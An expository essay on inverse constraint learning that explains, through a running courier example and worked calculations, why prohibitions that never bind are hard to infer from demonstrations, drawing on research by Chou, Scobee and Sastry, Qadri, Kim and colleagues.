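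Learners often infer less than the theorem's upper limit allows. If the demonstrator minimises distance, a straight stretch of a route has no shorter alternative, so the learner gets nothing from it. For the same reason, the 2018 method could not be certain about parts of a region along its long straight edges, since no shorter path cut into them by only one step. Restricted movement also hides rules. A train on a single track has no alternative path, so a learner can't infer from its journeys who may enter the fields beside it.

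### A town of 25 squares

Chou and colleagues illustrate these limits with a 5-by-5 grid that contains a forbidden U-shaped region. A traveller can move to any of the eight neighbouring squares and always takes the shortest permitted path. Before any demonstration, each square may be permitted or forbidden, so there are $2^{25}$, or about 33.6 million, possible maps. The table lists how many remain after each of four demonstrations.

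| Number of demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps that fit the demonstrated paths | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Maps that also fit the declined shorter paths | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The 256 maps in the first row come from eight squares that the traveller never entered, each of which may or may not be forbidden ($2^8 = 256$). A learner that uses only the traveller's route cannot determine whether any particular one is forbidden. If it also uses the shorter paths that the traveller did not take, it can determine this for six of the eight squares.

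The last two squares stay uncertain however many trips the learner watches, because no task has a shorter path that goes through just one of them and is otherwise permitted. The learner knows that at least one is forbidden but not which, so three maps remain possible. In fact both are forbidden, and both lie close enough to the edge for the theorem to allow certainty. The traveller's preference for short paths prevents that certainty, because it never gives the traveller a reason to choose between the two squares.

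### Assuming a shape

Most people who saw the courier avoid the garden would conclude that the lawn is off limits too, because they expect forbidden places to have simple shapes. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) builds this kind of expectation into the learner. If the forbidden region is a rectangle whose sides line up with the map, and two points are known to be forbidden, then everything in the smallest such rectangle containing both is forbidden too. The learner can therefore infer that the lawn is forbidden from two opposite corners of the garden. If the region is only assumed to be convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes, the learner can infer that every point on the straight line between any two forbidden points is also forbidden.

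A half-plane needs even less evidence. If the rule forbids everything north of some east–west line, a single point known to be forbidden shows that everything further north is forbidden too. In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) build more complicated regions by combining half-planes.

These extensions keep the guarantee of the original method as long as the assumed family of shapes includes the true one. The true forbidden region always fits the data, so it is one of the candidates. If every candidate contains a point, the true region must contain it too.

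Assuming a shape for the forbidden region makes it possible to learn rules with many dimensions. In a 2019 simulation, Chou and colleagues used seven demonstrations to recover, almost exactly, a six-dimensional limit on the position and tilt of a robot arm carrying a cup. Two demonstrations were enough to recover limits on how fast a small drone could rotate. The researchers chose informative demonstrations. For example, the arm's most efficient movement was an arc that went beyond the position limit, so the limit cut the arc short.

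They also repeated their experiment with a U-shaped region, using 35 journeys between random points instead of six chosen ones. The program learned more about which places were permitted but was slower to learn the forbidden region, because many of the journeys never touched it. They note that this would slow any method of recovering constraints.

The guarantee fails if the assumed shape is too simple. Suppose the true region is two separate rectangles but the learner assumes there is only one. Once it identifies a forbidden point in each, it will mark all the permitted ground between them as forbidden. Something similar happened with the U-shaped region, which takes three rectangles to describe. After the second demonstration, two rectangles were still enough to explain the data, and the program marked some permitted ground as forbidden. The third demonstration required another rectangle,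 and the error disappeared.

This program started with one rectangle and added more only when the data required them. Chou and colleagues prove that every rectangle found this way overlaps the true forbidden region, so none lies entirely in permitted space. But they note that no amount of data can guarantee enough rectangles to cover that region, because the demonstrations may never activate some part of the constraint.

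A learner that assumes too few forbidden regions can wrongly rule out a slack prohibition. Suppose the garden lies north of the street and the yard lies south of it. One forbidden rectangle explains why the courier avoids the garden. A rectangle that covered parts of both places would also cover a stretch of the street, where the courier walks every day. A learner that assumes a single rectangle will therefore conclude with certainty that the yard is permitted. If it allows two rectangles, it will correctly classify the yard as unknown. Allowing too many rectangles never causes this error, but it leaves more places classified as unknown.

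Assuming what a rule depends on can reveal forbidden regions farther from the demonstrations than assuming what shape those regions have. In the 2018 paper, a simulated robot crossed hilly ground, where it would slip if the slope was too steep. The learner assumed that the rule depended only on steepness, and it recovered the exact limit from one demonstration. It could then mark every hillside on the map that was too steep, including those far from the robot's path.

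If we assume that the courier's rule concerns private land, and we know that the yard is private, we can infer from the detour around the garden that the yard is forbidden too. We can thus learn a slack prohibition from a binding one. But a rule against walking through gardens explains the deliveries equally well, so the inference about the yard is only as strong as our reason for thinking that the rule is about ownership.

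### Why a slack rule drops out of the equations

Comparing whole paths requires a demonstrator who has found the best one, and people often settle for a path that they can't improve by small changes. The 2020 method asks only for this weaker property, called local optimality. It relies on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a locally best solution to a problem with constraints must satisfy, under mild technical assumptions. If the demonstrator minimises a cost $c(x)$ subject to rules $g_i(x) \le 0$, there must be multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ such that

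$$\nabla c(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla g_i(x) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_i\, g_i(x) = 0 \text{ for every } i.$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the slope in each direction. The equation on the right is complementary slackness.

A problem with one variable shows where the conditions come from. A van driver would ideally drive at 40 km/h on a certain road, and the cost of driving at $v$ is $(v-40)^2$. The speed limit is $L$, so the rule is $v - L \le 0$. The slope of the cost is $2(v-40)$, and the slope of $v - L$ is 1.

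If the driver's best speed is below the limit, the driver can go slightly faster or slightly slower. Neither change can reduce the cost, so the slope of the cost is zero. This gives $v = 40$, and the first KKT condition, $2(v-40)+\lambda=0$, then gives $\lambda = 0$. If the best speed is exactly at the limit, the driver can only slow down. The slope must then be zero or negative, since otherwise slowing down would reduce the cost, and $\lambda = 2(40-v)$ cancels it. In both cases, either the multiplier or the distance to the limit is zero, so their product is zero.

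A learner uses the same equations in reverse. Suppose it knows the cost function and sees the driver going 30 km/h. The first condition gives $\lambda = 20$. Because $\lambda$ is positive, the driver must be exactly at the limit, so $L = 30$. At 31 km/h the cost would be 81 instead of 100. This drop of 19 is close to the 20 per km/h that $\lambda$ gives for a small increase in the limit.

Now suppose the driver does 40. The first condition gives $\lambda = 0$, and $L$ no longer appears in it. The only remaining requirement is $40 \le L$, so the limit could be 40, 50 or 130, or there could be no limit. With several rules, each slack rule's term drops out of the sum in the same way, and the remaining terms depend only on the rules that bind.

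The calculation also depends on knowing the demonstrator's cost function. If the driver's ideal speed might be 30, then driving at 30 is no longer evidence of a limit. Chou and colleagues tested this with two demonstrations that went around an obstacle. The range of motives the learner allowed for mattered more than the number of unknowns. With 20 unknown cost weights, all of which penalised long paths, the learner still recovered the obstacle exactly. With only two unknown weights that could be negative, it learned nothing, because the demonstrator might have been trying to make the path as long as possible in an empty space.

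Chou and colleagues prove that a learner can never identify more of a forbidden region with certainty from demonstrations known only to be locally optimal than from globally optimal ones. In one of their examples, two paths bend around a rectangular obstacle. If these are the best possible paths, the learner can infer from the shortcuts they avoid that part of the rectangle is forbidden. If they are known only to be locally optimal, a barrier with no thickness that just touches both bends would also explain them, so the learner can't be certain that any area is forbidden.

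A learner that uses only the KKT conditions also misses the garden ban entirely, because no small shift improves a walk along the street. But the weaker assumption has a practical advantage, because the learner doesn't have to find paths better than the demonstrated one. When movement is complicated, random sampling finds only a small share of those paths, and Chou and colleagues found that their KKT method learned more than the sampling methods in those cases.

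Later methods add other preferences to the conditions. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use a penalty that pulls the learned rule's boundary towards the demonstrated behaviour, which favours binding rules over slack ones.

### Where failure is already unavoidable

The methods of Chou and colleagues mark a place as forbidden only if the data imply that it is. Other constraint inference methods mark places that the learner's trial policies visit but the expert does not. Qadri and colleagues found that, under ideal conditions, the region these other methods recover includes both the states where the rule is already broken and those from which breaking it is unavoidable, as with the bicycle on the steep lane. Control engineers call the first group the failure set and the two together the backward reachable tube.

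The argument concerns the demonstrator and applies to any learner. An expert who has to avoid only the failure set must also stay out of the tube, since everyone who enters it goes on to fail. That expert therefore has the same policies available as one who has to avoid the whole tube, which contains the failure set, and the same policy is best for both. Forbidding the rest of the tube adds no restriction once failure itself is forbidden, so safe behaviour can't show whether the demonstrator's rule includes that ban.

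Qadri and colleagues then prove that a learner with ideal data recovers the tube exactly. The expert in this theorem has an entropy bonus and so visits every state that is compatible with never failing, at least occasionally. The learner first computes a policy with no prohibitions, which visits every state. It then gives each state $s$ the score

$$\hat{c}(s) = \log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

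where $\rho$ is how often each policy visits the state. The score is infinite where the expert never goes and finite everywhere else. Since the expert goes everywhere outside the tube, the infinite scores mark out the tube.

Under this assumption even the yard becomes learnable, but Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that such full coverage is hard to guarantee, and they suggest pooling demonstrations of many tasks to get closer to it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), which builds on their theorem, points out that without full coverage, the learned forbidden set also includes safe states that the learner's policy visits but the expert's demonstrations don't, so the learned rule is stricter than the real one.

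Qadri and colleagues tested the theory with two simulated cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle. Both cars moved forward at a base speed of 0.6, and a disturbance such as wind could push them at up to 0.6 in each direction. The agile car could change its speed and its rate of turn by up to 1.5 either way, and the less agile car by up to 0.7.

These numbers make a large difference when a car is heading straight for the obstacle with the wind behind it. The agile car can reverse at 0.9, so it can back away against a wind of 0.6. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so the wind carries it forward at 0.5, and it will crash unless it has room to turn. For this car, the tube extends well beyond the obstacle.

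For each car, Qadri and colleagues trained expert drivers who knew where the obstacle was and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and destinations. They gave these to the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues and computed the true tubes from the equations of motion for comparison. For both cars, the learned region resembled the computed tube. The agile car's region nearly matched the obstacle, and the less agile car's was larger. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to places that the demonstrations covered poorly. They suggest that earlier researchers mistook the tube for the rule because they often used agile systems, in which the two nearly coincide.

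A learned region therefore reflects the demonstrator's abilities as well as the rule, which affects how well it transfers to other vehicles. Qadri and colleagues derive the consequences mathematically. A region learned from a very agile car suits a clumsier one, because the region is almost the obstacle itself and the clumsier car's planner can calculate how early to turn. A region learned from a clumsy car makes an agile one too cautious, because it forbids places from which the agile car could still easily avoid the obstacle.

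A region learned from a moderately agile car also makes a clumsy car too cautious. The clumsy car's planner treats the whole region as an obstacle and adds its own safety margin to the margin the region already includes. If the region is large enough, the planner may find no permitted route. As long as the learned region contains the true obstacle, all these errors are on the side of caution.

Qadri and colleagues propose to recover the obstacle itself by collecting demonstrations from systems with different abilities, learning a region from each, and keeping only the part that all the regions share. A courier whose bicycle has good brakes would ride down the steep lane that the courier with bad brakes avoids, so the shared region would exclude the lane but still contain the garden. This method only removes places that at least one demonstrator enters, so the legal towpath could stay in the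 shared region along with the yard.

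## How much evidence an absence provides

A demonstrator who sometimes errs may leave a route unused by chance, so the route's absence from the demonstrations can't establish a prohibition with the certainty Chou and colleagues aimed for. It can still make a prohibition more probable, and for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator we can calculate by how much.

### Weighing a missing route

In Scobee and Sastry's Boltzmann model of trajectories, if a prohibition $C$ holds and none of $N$ independent demonstrations $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N$ breaks it, the probability of seeing them all is

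$$P(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta R(\xi_i)}.$$

$Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all permitted trajectories. If even one demonstration breaks the rule, the probability is zero, which eliminates the hypothesis.

Closing one route does not change the reward of another, so the prohibition affects only $Z$. Let $p$ be the probability that the demonstrator would enter the forbidden set on a given trip if it were allowed. The forbidden trajectories then make up a share $p$ of the original sum $Z_0$, which leaves $Z(C) = (1-p)Z_0$. The gain in log-likelihood from adding the prohibition is therefore

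$$N \ln\frac{Z_0}{Z(C)} = -N\ln(1-p).$$

This quantity is measured in nats. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by $e$, or about 2.7, and 3 nats multiply them by about 20. If the demonstrator would have entered the set with probability $p = 0.5$ had it not been prohibited, each compliant trip provides 0.69 nats of evidence for the prohibition. When $p$ is small, each trip provides about $p$ nats.

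Suppose the courier has a $\beta$ of 1 per minute and can go through the garden (5 minutes), the street (7) or the yard (15). If the garden were open, the courier would cross it on 88% of trips. Each trip by the street provides 2.13 nats of evidence for a garden ban, and twenty such trips provide 42.5. Someone who initially gave the ban a one-in-a-billion chance would then put the odds in its favour at about three billion to one.

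For the yard, we first exclude the garden, since the evidence against it is so strong. The chance that the courier would use an open yard is then

$$p = \frac{e^{-15}}{e^{-7}+e^{-15}} \approx 0.000335.$$

Twenty trips via the street provide 0.0067 nats of evidence for the yard ban, which multiplies its odds by 1.007. At twenty trips a month, reaching 3 nats would take about 8,900 trips, or 37 years.

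An absence also provides less evidence when there are many equally good alternatives. If a town has 100 equally quick streets and one is closed to couriers, a courier who was allowed to use that street would take it on 1% of trips, so it takes about 300 trips that avoid it to provide 3 nats of evidence that it is closed. Shah and colleagues describe the same effect in their grids. Forbidding an unvisited state on one of the best paths greatly changes the likelihood of the demonstrations, especially if there are few ways around it, while forbidding a state at the edge of the map hardly changes it.

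If a learner wrongly assumes that the courier knows about the 6-minute shopping arcade, it will treat the same twenty trips as 26 nats of evidence for an arcade ban that doesn't exist.

### How the answer depends on the assumed noise

The figure of 8,900 trips depends heavily on $\beta$, which nobody has measured for this courier. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| $\beta$ (per minute) | Garden ban, nats from 20 trips | Yard ban, nats from 20 trips | Trips needed for 3 nats on the yard |
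|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.2 | 7.4 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 26.0 | 0.36 | 165 |
| 1 | 42.5 | 0.0067 | 8,900 |
| 2 | 80.4 | 0.000002 | 27 million |
| Perfect optimiser | Certain after one trip | 0 | No number is enough |

A careful courier gives strong evidence about whether the garden is forbidden and almost none about the yard. A careless courier gives weaker evidence about the garden but stronger evidence about the yard, because they would often have wandered into the yard if it were open. The last row is the statistical counterpart of the complementary slackness condition that Zhang and colleagues use.

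The amount of evidence depends on how the courier's errors are distributed as well as on how frequent they are. Suppose the courier normally takes the best permitted route, but on one morning in 100 picks at random among the street, the towpath and, if it is open, the yard. The chance of entering an open yard is one in 300 per trip, so it takes about 900 trips without entering the yard to provide 3 nats of evidence that it is closed. Under this model a long detour is as likely as a short one, whereas the Boltzmann formula makes long detours extremely rare.

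*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) studies how much various kinds of error reveal about a person's reward. It proves that a Boltzmann-rational person's policy can identify a reward completely in cases where a perfectly rational person's policy reveals nothing about it. The paper also describes a driving simulation in which a car had one of four sets of preferences and planned either a shorter or longer way ahead. Cars that planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four sets, merging between two other cars, so their behaviour gave only 0.004 nats of information about which set they had. Cars that planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if their preferences gave enough weight to speed, and their behaviour gave 0.70 nats.

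A learner with the wrong model of a person's errors can do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs, though Chan and colleagues found that modelling the right kind of bias with the wrong strength often still worked well. In the yard example, an error in strength alone is serious. If the courier's true $\beta$ is 1 but the learner assumes 0.5, the learner multiplies the odds of a yard ban by 20 after 165 trips, when the correct factor is 1.06.

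It is hard to estimate $\beta$ from the deliveries. If the courier has taken the street every time and the garden is closed, the best-fitting value of $\beta$ is infinite, because a courier who never makes mistakes is the most likely to produce a record without any. At that value, the yard's absence from the record is no evidence of a prohibition. A learner could estimate $\beta$ from mistakes, such as occasional trips along the towpath, but it would need enough of them, and it would have to assume that the courier mistakenly enters yards in the same way as towpaths.

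### What a count of zero rules out

If an event does not occur in $N$ independent trials, the rule of three gives about $3/N$ as the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its rate. At a rate of $3/N$, the chance of seeing no events is $(1-3/N)^N$, or about $e^{-3}$, which is 5%. *Missing data as data*, which credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, gives the example of a city where nobody reports a burglary. If 99% of residents have answered, burglary must at least be rare, but if only 10% have, we know much less.

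In drug safety, regulators require the same calculation for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the absence of a side effect from the trials does not show that the drug can't cause it, and that the calculation can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, since the upper limit it gives depends only on the size of the trial.

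A year of 240 deliveries without a yard crossing gives an upper limit of 1.25% on the crossing rate, or one trip in 80. But a courier who was free to use the yard would cross it only about once in 3,000 trips, so the limit is 37 times too high to distinguish a ban from freedom. It falls low enough after about 9,000 trips without a crossing. This is essentially the number needed for 3 nats of evidence, because both calculations find the point at which a free courier would have only a 5% chance of never crossing the yard.

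Even a very low limit would not by itself establish a prohibition. The same 1.25% applies to the garden, the yard, the towpath and travel by helicopter, since none of them appears in the record. It describes how often the courier uses each under that year's circumstances, whereas a prohibition concerns what the courier would do if using the yard were advantageous. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who read that a drug had no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. For a prohibition, we should also ask how often the demonstrator had a reason to break it. The courier had no reason to use the yard on any of the 240 trips.

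### What constraint inference missed and what it invented

Scobee and Sastry tested their method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid. A traveller who preferred short paths moved from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, one square at a time, in any of eight directions. Some squares, some directions of movement and one type of terrain were forbidden. The program received the layout, the preference for short paths and 100 demonstrations, but not the prohibitions.

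The program added one prohibition at a time, each time choosing the one that ruled out the largest share of the journeys it still predicted. It found a forbidden terrain type, a forbidden direction and forbidden squares, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. That move takes the traveller away from the goal, so the program predicted that almost nobody would make it even without a ban, and its absence from 100 journeys was little evidence of one.

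In a second experiment, Scobee and Sastry used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into squares one foot wide and estimated the walkers' ordinary preferences from recordings made without the obstacle. The program then detected an obstacle in the middle of the room, but marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered. With those squares closed, walkers had little reason to enter the obstacle's other squares, so closing them too would hardly have improved the fit to the recordings. The program also marked three squares outside the obstacle. Scobee and Sastry note that a more sensitive setting would have found more of the obstacle but could also have produced more false alarms.

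*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extended the method to settings where actions have uncertain results. The evidence for a prohibition again comes from a ratio of normalising sums like $Z_0/Z(C)$, but the calculation now averages over what might happen at each step. The rules also let a demonstrator take an action if its chance of leading to a forbidden state is below a limit. In the paper's test, a simulated traveller slipped in a random wrong direction on one move in ten.

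With 100 demonstrations, the first few prohibitions the program added raised the likelihood greatly, but the gains fell off after the fourth. The fifth was correct, but the sixth wrongly prohibited a place on the edge of the area the traveller had covered, while real prohibitions outside that area went undetected. At that stage, prohibiting a permitted place near the traveller's usual paths raised the likelihood more than prohibiting a forbidden place far from them.

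### Why maximum likelihood forbids everything unseen

The gain $-N\ln(1-p)$ is never negative, so forbidding something that no demonstrator did cannot lower the likelihood. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the program may forbid any combination of states and actions, it always fits the demonstrations best by forbidding every state–action pair that does not appear in them.

For the courier, this means banning the whole town except the street. If the learner has already banned the garden and the yard, also banning the towpath, which is legal, would raise the log-likelihood of twenty trips by 0.000045 nats. That is no reason to believe in the ban, but maximum likelihood selects the highest-scoring hypothesis, however small the margin.

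Methods that start from a model of normal behaviour are prone to the same error. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues describe a program that learns what experts usually do and marks anything unlikely as forbidden. They argue that constraint inference, because it is given the reward, can separate forbidden states from permitted ones that offer little reward. This works for the garden but not for the yard, which offers as little reward as the towpath.

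### Thresholds and penalties on size

One way to avoid forbidding everything is to give the learner a short list of plausible rules to choose from. Scobee and Sastry mention this option, but in their experiments they instead stop adding prohibitions when the next one would reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence by too little. This divergence measures how far the predicted distribution of trajectories is from the demonstrated one. For a single added prohibition, it falls by exactly $-\ln(1-p)$, the evidence per demonstration.

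Scobee and Sastry preferred a threshold of 0.1 nats, which means a prohibition passes only if more than 9.5% of the trips expected without it would break it. The garden ban scores 2.13 and passes. The yard ban scores 0.000335 and fails, and it would still fail after 8,900 trips or 8,900,000, because the threshold applies to the average per trip. Scobee and Sastry chose a measure that does not grow with the number of demonstrations so that one threshold would suit data sets of any size, but this also means that a slack prohibition can never accumulate enough evidence to pass.

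Lowering the threshold admits rules with less support. In Scobee and Sastry's simulations, a lower threshold increased the share of inferred prohibitions that were false, especially with fewer than ten demonstrations. More demonstrations reduced the number of false prohibitions because the traveller visited more of the permitted squares. Shah and colleagues report that thresholds between 0.01 and 2 nats are usual. At 2 nats, a prohibition passes only if the demonstrator would otherwise have broken it on at least 86% of trips, so the garden ban would only just qualify. With a threshold of 0.05, their program found about 96% of the forbidden tiles on average over 50 simulated data sets, and about 87% of the tiles it marked were actually forbidden.

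Baert and colleagues use a tolerance that has a similar effect. Their program searches for a policy that earns a high reward and stays fairly random while matching the expert's average behaviour to within a set margin. It penalizes a type of behaviour only if the mismatch reaches that margin. A policy that enters the yard once in 3,000 trips differs from the courier's by 0.0335 percentage points, so with any larger margin the program doesn't penalize entering the yard.

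With a penalty on the size of the forbidden set, the learner adds a prohibition only if it raises the total log-likelihood by more than the penalty. Suppose the penalty is a fixed 3 nats per prohibition. The garden ban passes this threshold after two trips, the yard ban after about 8,900, and a mistaken towpath ban only after 1.3 million trips with none on the towpath. By then a courier with $\beta$ at 1 would probably have taken the towpath by mistake at least once, which would rule the ban out. A fixed penalty can therefore eventually separate the yard from the towpath, but only if the learner has the right model of the courier's errors and several thousand years of trips to learn from.

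Scobee and Sastry considered penalising size but noted that the number of combinations to compare grows exponentially. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) avoids listing them by training a neural network to estimate whether each action in each state is permitted. A penalty pushes the network's outputs towards "permitted", to explain the expert's behaviour with few prohibitions. The network is trained by comparing the expert's trajectories with simulated ones from a policy that obeys the rules learned so far. For the courier, a batch of 100 simulated trips has only about a 3% chance of including one through the yard. Most batches therefore provide no direct information about the yard, and the network's output there depends on how it generalises from other places.

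### Priors over prohibitions

A Bayesian learner begins with a probability for each possible rule and multiplies that rule's odds by the strength of the evidence. Scobee and Sastry, and Anwar and colleagues, start by treating all the sets of prohibitions they consider as equally probable. If every combination of places is possible, this seemingly neutral choice gives each place a 50% chance of being forbidden before anyone has made a delivery.

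Suppose we know that the garden is closed and have no view about the yard and the towpath. There are four possibilities: both are open, both are closed, only the yard is closed, or only the towpath is closed. After twenty deliveries, the probability that both are closed is 25.1%, and the probability that both are open is 24.9%. Maximum likelihood gives only the most likely answer, that both are closed. In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) instead infer a probability distribution over constraints, which in this example would show that the deliveries provide almost no evidence about either place.

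The next table shows how little the deliveries change the probability of a yard ban when $\beta$ is 1 and the garden is known to be closed.

| Initial probability of a yard ban | After 20 trips | After 240 trips (1 year) | After 8,900 trips (37 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.06% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 50% | 50.2% | 52.0% | 95% |
| 90% | 90.06% | 90.7% | 99.4% |

Two observers who disagree about the yard at the start of the year will disagree almost as much at the end, though both will be sure about the garden. If the demonstrator were a perfect optimiser, the observers' beliefs about the yard would not change at all.

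In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe a program that lets the user choose a confidence level. It is designed to return a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. With few demonstrations, the constraint has to forbid a great deal, so the resulting policy earns little reward. With more demonstrations, the program can relax the constraint. It also reports whether there are enough demonstrations for the policy to reach a reward level the user has set. If there are not, the user can collect more.

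This test is useful when excess caution reduces performance. On the courier's usual task, however, avoiding the yard and the towpath adds no time. A policy that avoids both can reach the desired reward, so the program could report that it has enough demonstrations without establishing whether either place is prohibited. The policy would then avoid the towpath unnecessarily, since only the yard is prohibited.

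With a prior, an observer can also calculate how strongly evidence for the garden ban supports a wider rule about private land. Suppose the observer assigns a 50% probability to no rule, 25% to a rule against walking through gardens and 25% to a rule against entering any private land, including the yard. Twenty deliveries nearly rule out the first possibility but barely distinguish between the other two, so the probability of a yard ban rises from 25% to 50%. Another year of deliveries raises it only to about 52%.

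## Constraint-inference experiments with varied tasks and simulated alternatives

A rule that is slack on one task may bind on another. Suppose the courier gains a customer on the far side of the railway. The street crosses the tracks by a bridge and takes 7 minutes, while a path through the yard would take 5. The courier takes the street. With the garden already excluded, a courier with a $\beta$ of 1 per minute would cross the yard on 88% of such trips if it were open, so each trip by the street provides 2.1 nats of evidence that the yard is forbidden. Two such trips multiply the odds of a yard ban by about 70, which would take more than 50 years of deliveries to the usual customer.

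The yard doesn't have to be the fastest route for this to work, as long as it is nearly as fast as the street.

| Minutes through the yard, when the street takes 7 | Nats for a yard ban per street trip | Trips needed for 3 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0003 | 8,900 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 62 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 10 |
| 7 | 0.69 | 5 |
| 5 | 2.13 | 2 |

If the courier never errs, one trip like the one in the last row shows that something on the yard route is forbidden, while the trips in the first three rows don't show whether anything there is forbidden.

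The program can learn the yard ban even if tempting trips are fairly rare. If one delivery in 100 goes to the customer across the railway, the record reaches 3 nats of evidence after about 140 deliveries, or seven months. But the program has to add up the evidence from all the trips. If it instead applied Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1 nats to the average trip, it would accept the ban only if at least one delivery in 21 crossed the railway.

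New tasks can also show that a place is permitted. If a new customer lives beside the canal and the courier takes the towpath to get there, that single trip rules out a towpath ban. In both cases, the result depends on where the new customers live. Adding a hundred customers on the depot's side of the tracks could leave it just as uncertain whether the yard is prohibited.

### Learning one rule from many tasks

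Kim and colleagues designed a method that pools tasks in this way. The tasks share an environment and a rule but have different rewards, all of which the learner knows. The method is a game between two parts of a program. One part, the policy player, finds the highest-reward policy for each task under the current candidate rule. The other, the constraint player, looks for the rule that those policies break most and the experts' policies break least. With $K$ tasks, it chooses the function $c$ that maximises, in essence,

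$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_k,c)-J(\pi_k^{E},c)\Big].$$

Here $J(\pi,c)$ is the total of $c$ that a policy $\pi$ collects on an average trip, $\pi_k$ is the learner's policy for task $k$, and $\pi_k^E$ is the expert's. The program considers only rules that every expert obeyed. It scores each rule against all the policies it has tried so far, so it doesn't keep switching between two bad answers.

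For the courier, this works like the loop in single-task methods, except that the best unrestricted policy for the new customer goes through the yard. The constraint player therefore assigns a high $c$ to the yard as well as the garden, and in the next round both policies take the street.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms, however, add an entropy bonus, which makes their policies visit every state at least occasionally. The constraint player then gains by forbidding every state the experts never visited, which is also the solution that maximum likelihood favours. To limit this, Kim and colleagues pool demonstrations from experts with different tasks, who together visit more states.

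They also prove a condition under which the demonstrations single out one rule. A policy can be written as a point in a space with one dimension for each state–action pair, where each coordinate is how often the policy takes that action in that state. A rule that caps the expected total of $c$ is a flat boundary in that space, with the safe policies on one side. Fixing such a boundary takes as many points as the space has dimensions, just as it takes two points to fix a line on a sheet of paper and three to fix a plane in a room.

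The learner therefore needs as many experts as there are state–action pairs, which could mean 200 for a town of 25 squares with eight directions of movement. Only experts exactly at the rule's limit count, meaning those who would have earned more by breaking it, and no expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others'.

Another part of the condition excludes outright bans. Each expert's policy must lie away from the outer edge of the space of possible policies, and any policy that never takes some available action is on that edge. A courier who never enters the yard is therefore always on the edge. The result suits soft constraints, such as an average of at most one garden crossing a month, where experts can use up their allowance, but it does not show how to recover a strict prohibition, even with 200 tempted couriers.

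Kim and colleagues' second guarantee has a weaker assumption, that every task, old or new, is drawn independently from the same distribution. After enough tasks, the learned rule will probably lead to policies that are nearly as safe and nearly as rewarding as the experts', on average over new tasks. The number of tasks required grows slowly with the number of candidate rules, but halving the permitted error quadruples it.

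### Ten routes through a maze

Kim and colleagues first tested single tasks with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for moving forward. One hidden rule limited its speed and another barred it from crossing a straight line. The learner was given the form of each rule and 20 demonstrations of each. After ten rounds of the game, its estimates were within 0.01 of the true values. A version of Chou and colleagues' approach, which Kim and colleagues adapted to the same tasks, was off by about 0.25 and 0.31. When the demonstrators' movements included random errors, the learner no longer recovered the rules exactly, but it earned more reward than the demonstrators and was as safe.

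The multi-task experiment used a maze of 100 squares, 36 of them wall. The robot could pass through the walls, but doing so incurred a penalty that the learner didn't know about. There were ten tasks, one for each square in the right-hand column, and each began from one of two places on the left.

A learner with demonstrations of a single task found all 36 wall squares but also marked 15 open squares as walls, including seven of the ten goals. Learning a separate map from each task and averaging the ten maps was no better, and marked 16 open squares as walls. When the learner looked for one rule that explained all ten tasks, its map matched the true maze in every square.

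This is a large improvement, and most of it comes from ruling out walls on squares that are actually open. The experiment provides less evidence about slack prohibitions, because both blocks of wall stood between the starting places and some of the goals, so a robot that ignored them would have saved time by going through. The experiment did not include a wall in a corner that the robot had no reason to visit during any of the ten tasks.

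### Does a rule matter if nobody will be tempted to break it?

Kim and colleagues don't consider such a region a serious problem, because a learner that never has a reason to go there doesn't need the rule.

A short calculation supports them. Suppose the yard is tempting on a fraction $q$ of tasks, and one demonstration of a tempting task is enough to teach the rule. After $K$ demonstrated tasks, the learner trespasses on the next one only if that task is tempting and none of the earlier ones was. The probability is

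$$q\,(1-q)^K.$$

With 100 demonstrated tasks, the chance that a temptation is absent from the demonstrations but arises in the next task is at most 0.37%, whatever the probability $q$ that a task includes it. A common temptation will almost certainly appear in the demonstrations, and a rare one will rarely cause a violation.

A low average may not be enough, though, when one violation could put someone in front of a train. The calculation also depends on future deliveries resembling past ones. If the firm starts serving customers across the railway only after the learner has finished training, $q$ rises above zero and the bound no longer applies. The learner could not have predicted this change from the earlier deliveries.

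Temptations also depend on the learner's abilities, so they can change even when the tasks stay the same. Kim and colleagues assume that actions have the same effects in every task. But on the usual delivery, a robot that crosses rough ground three times as fast as a person might get through the yard in 5 minutes, where the courier would need 15. The ban would then constrain the robot on the same task where it did not constrain the courier. Their argument is sound for a learner with the same tasks and limitations as the demonstrators, but many people who train robots want something faster or more versatile than the demonstrator.

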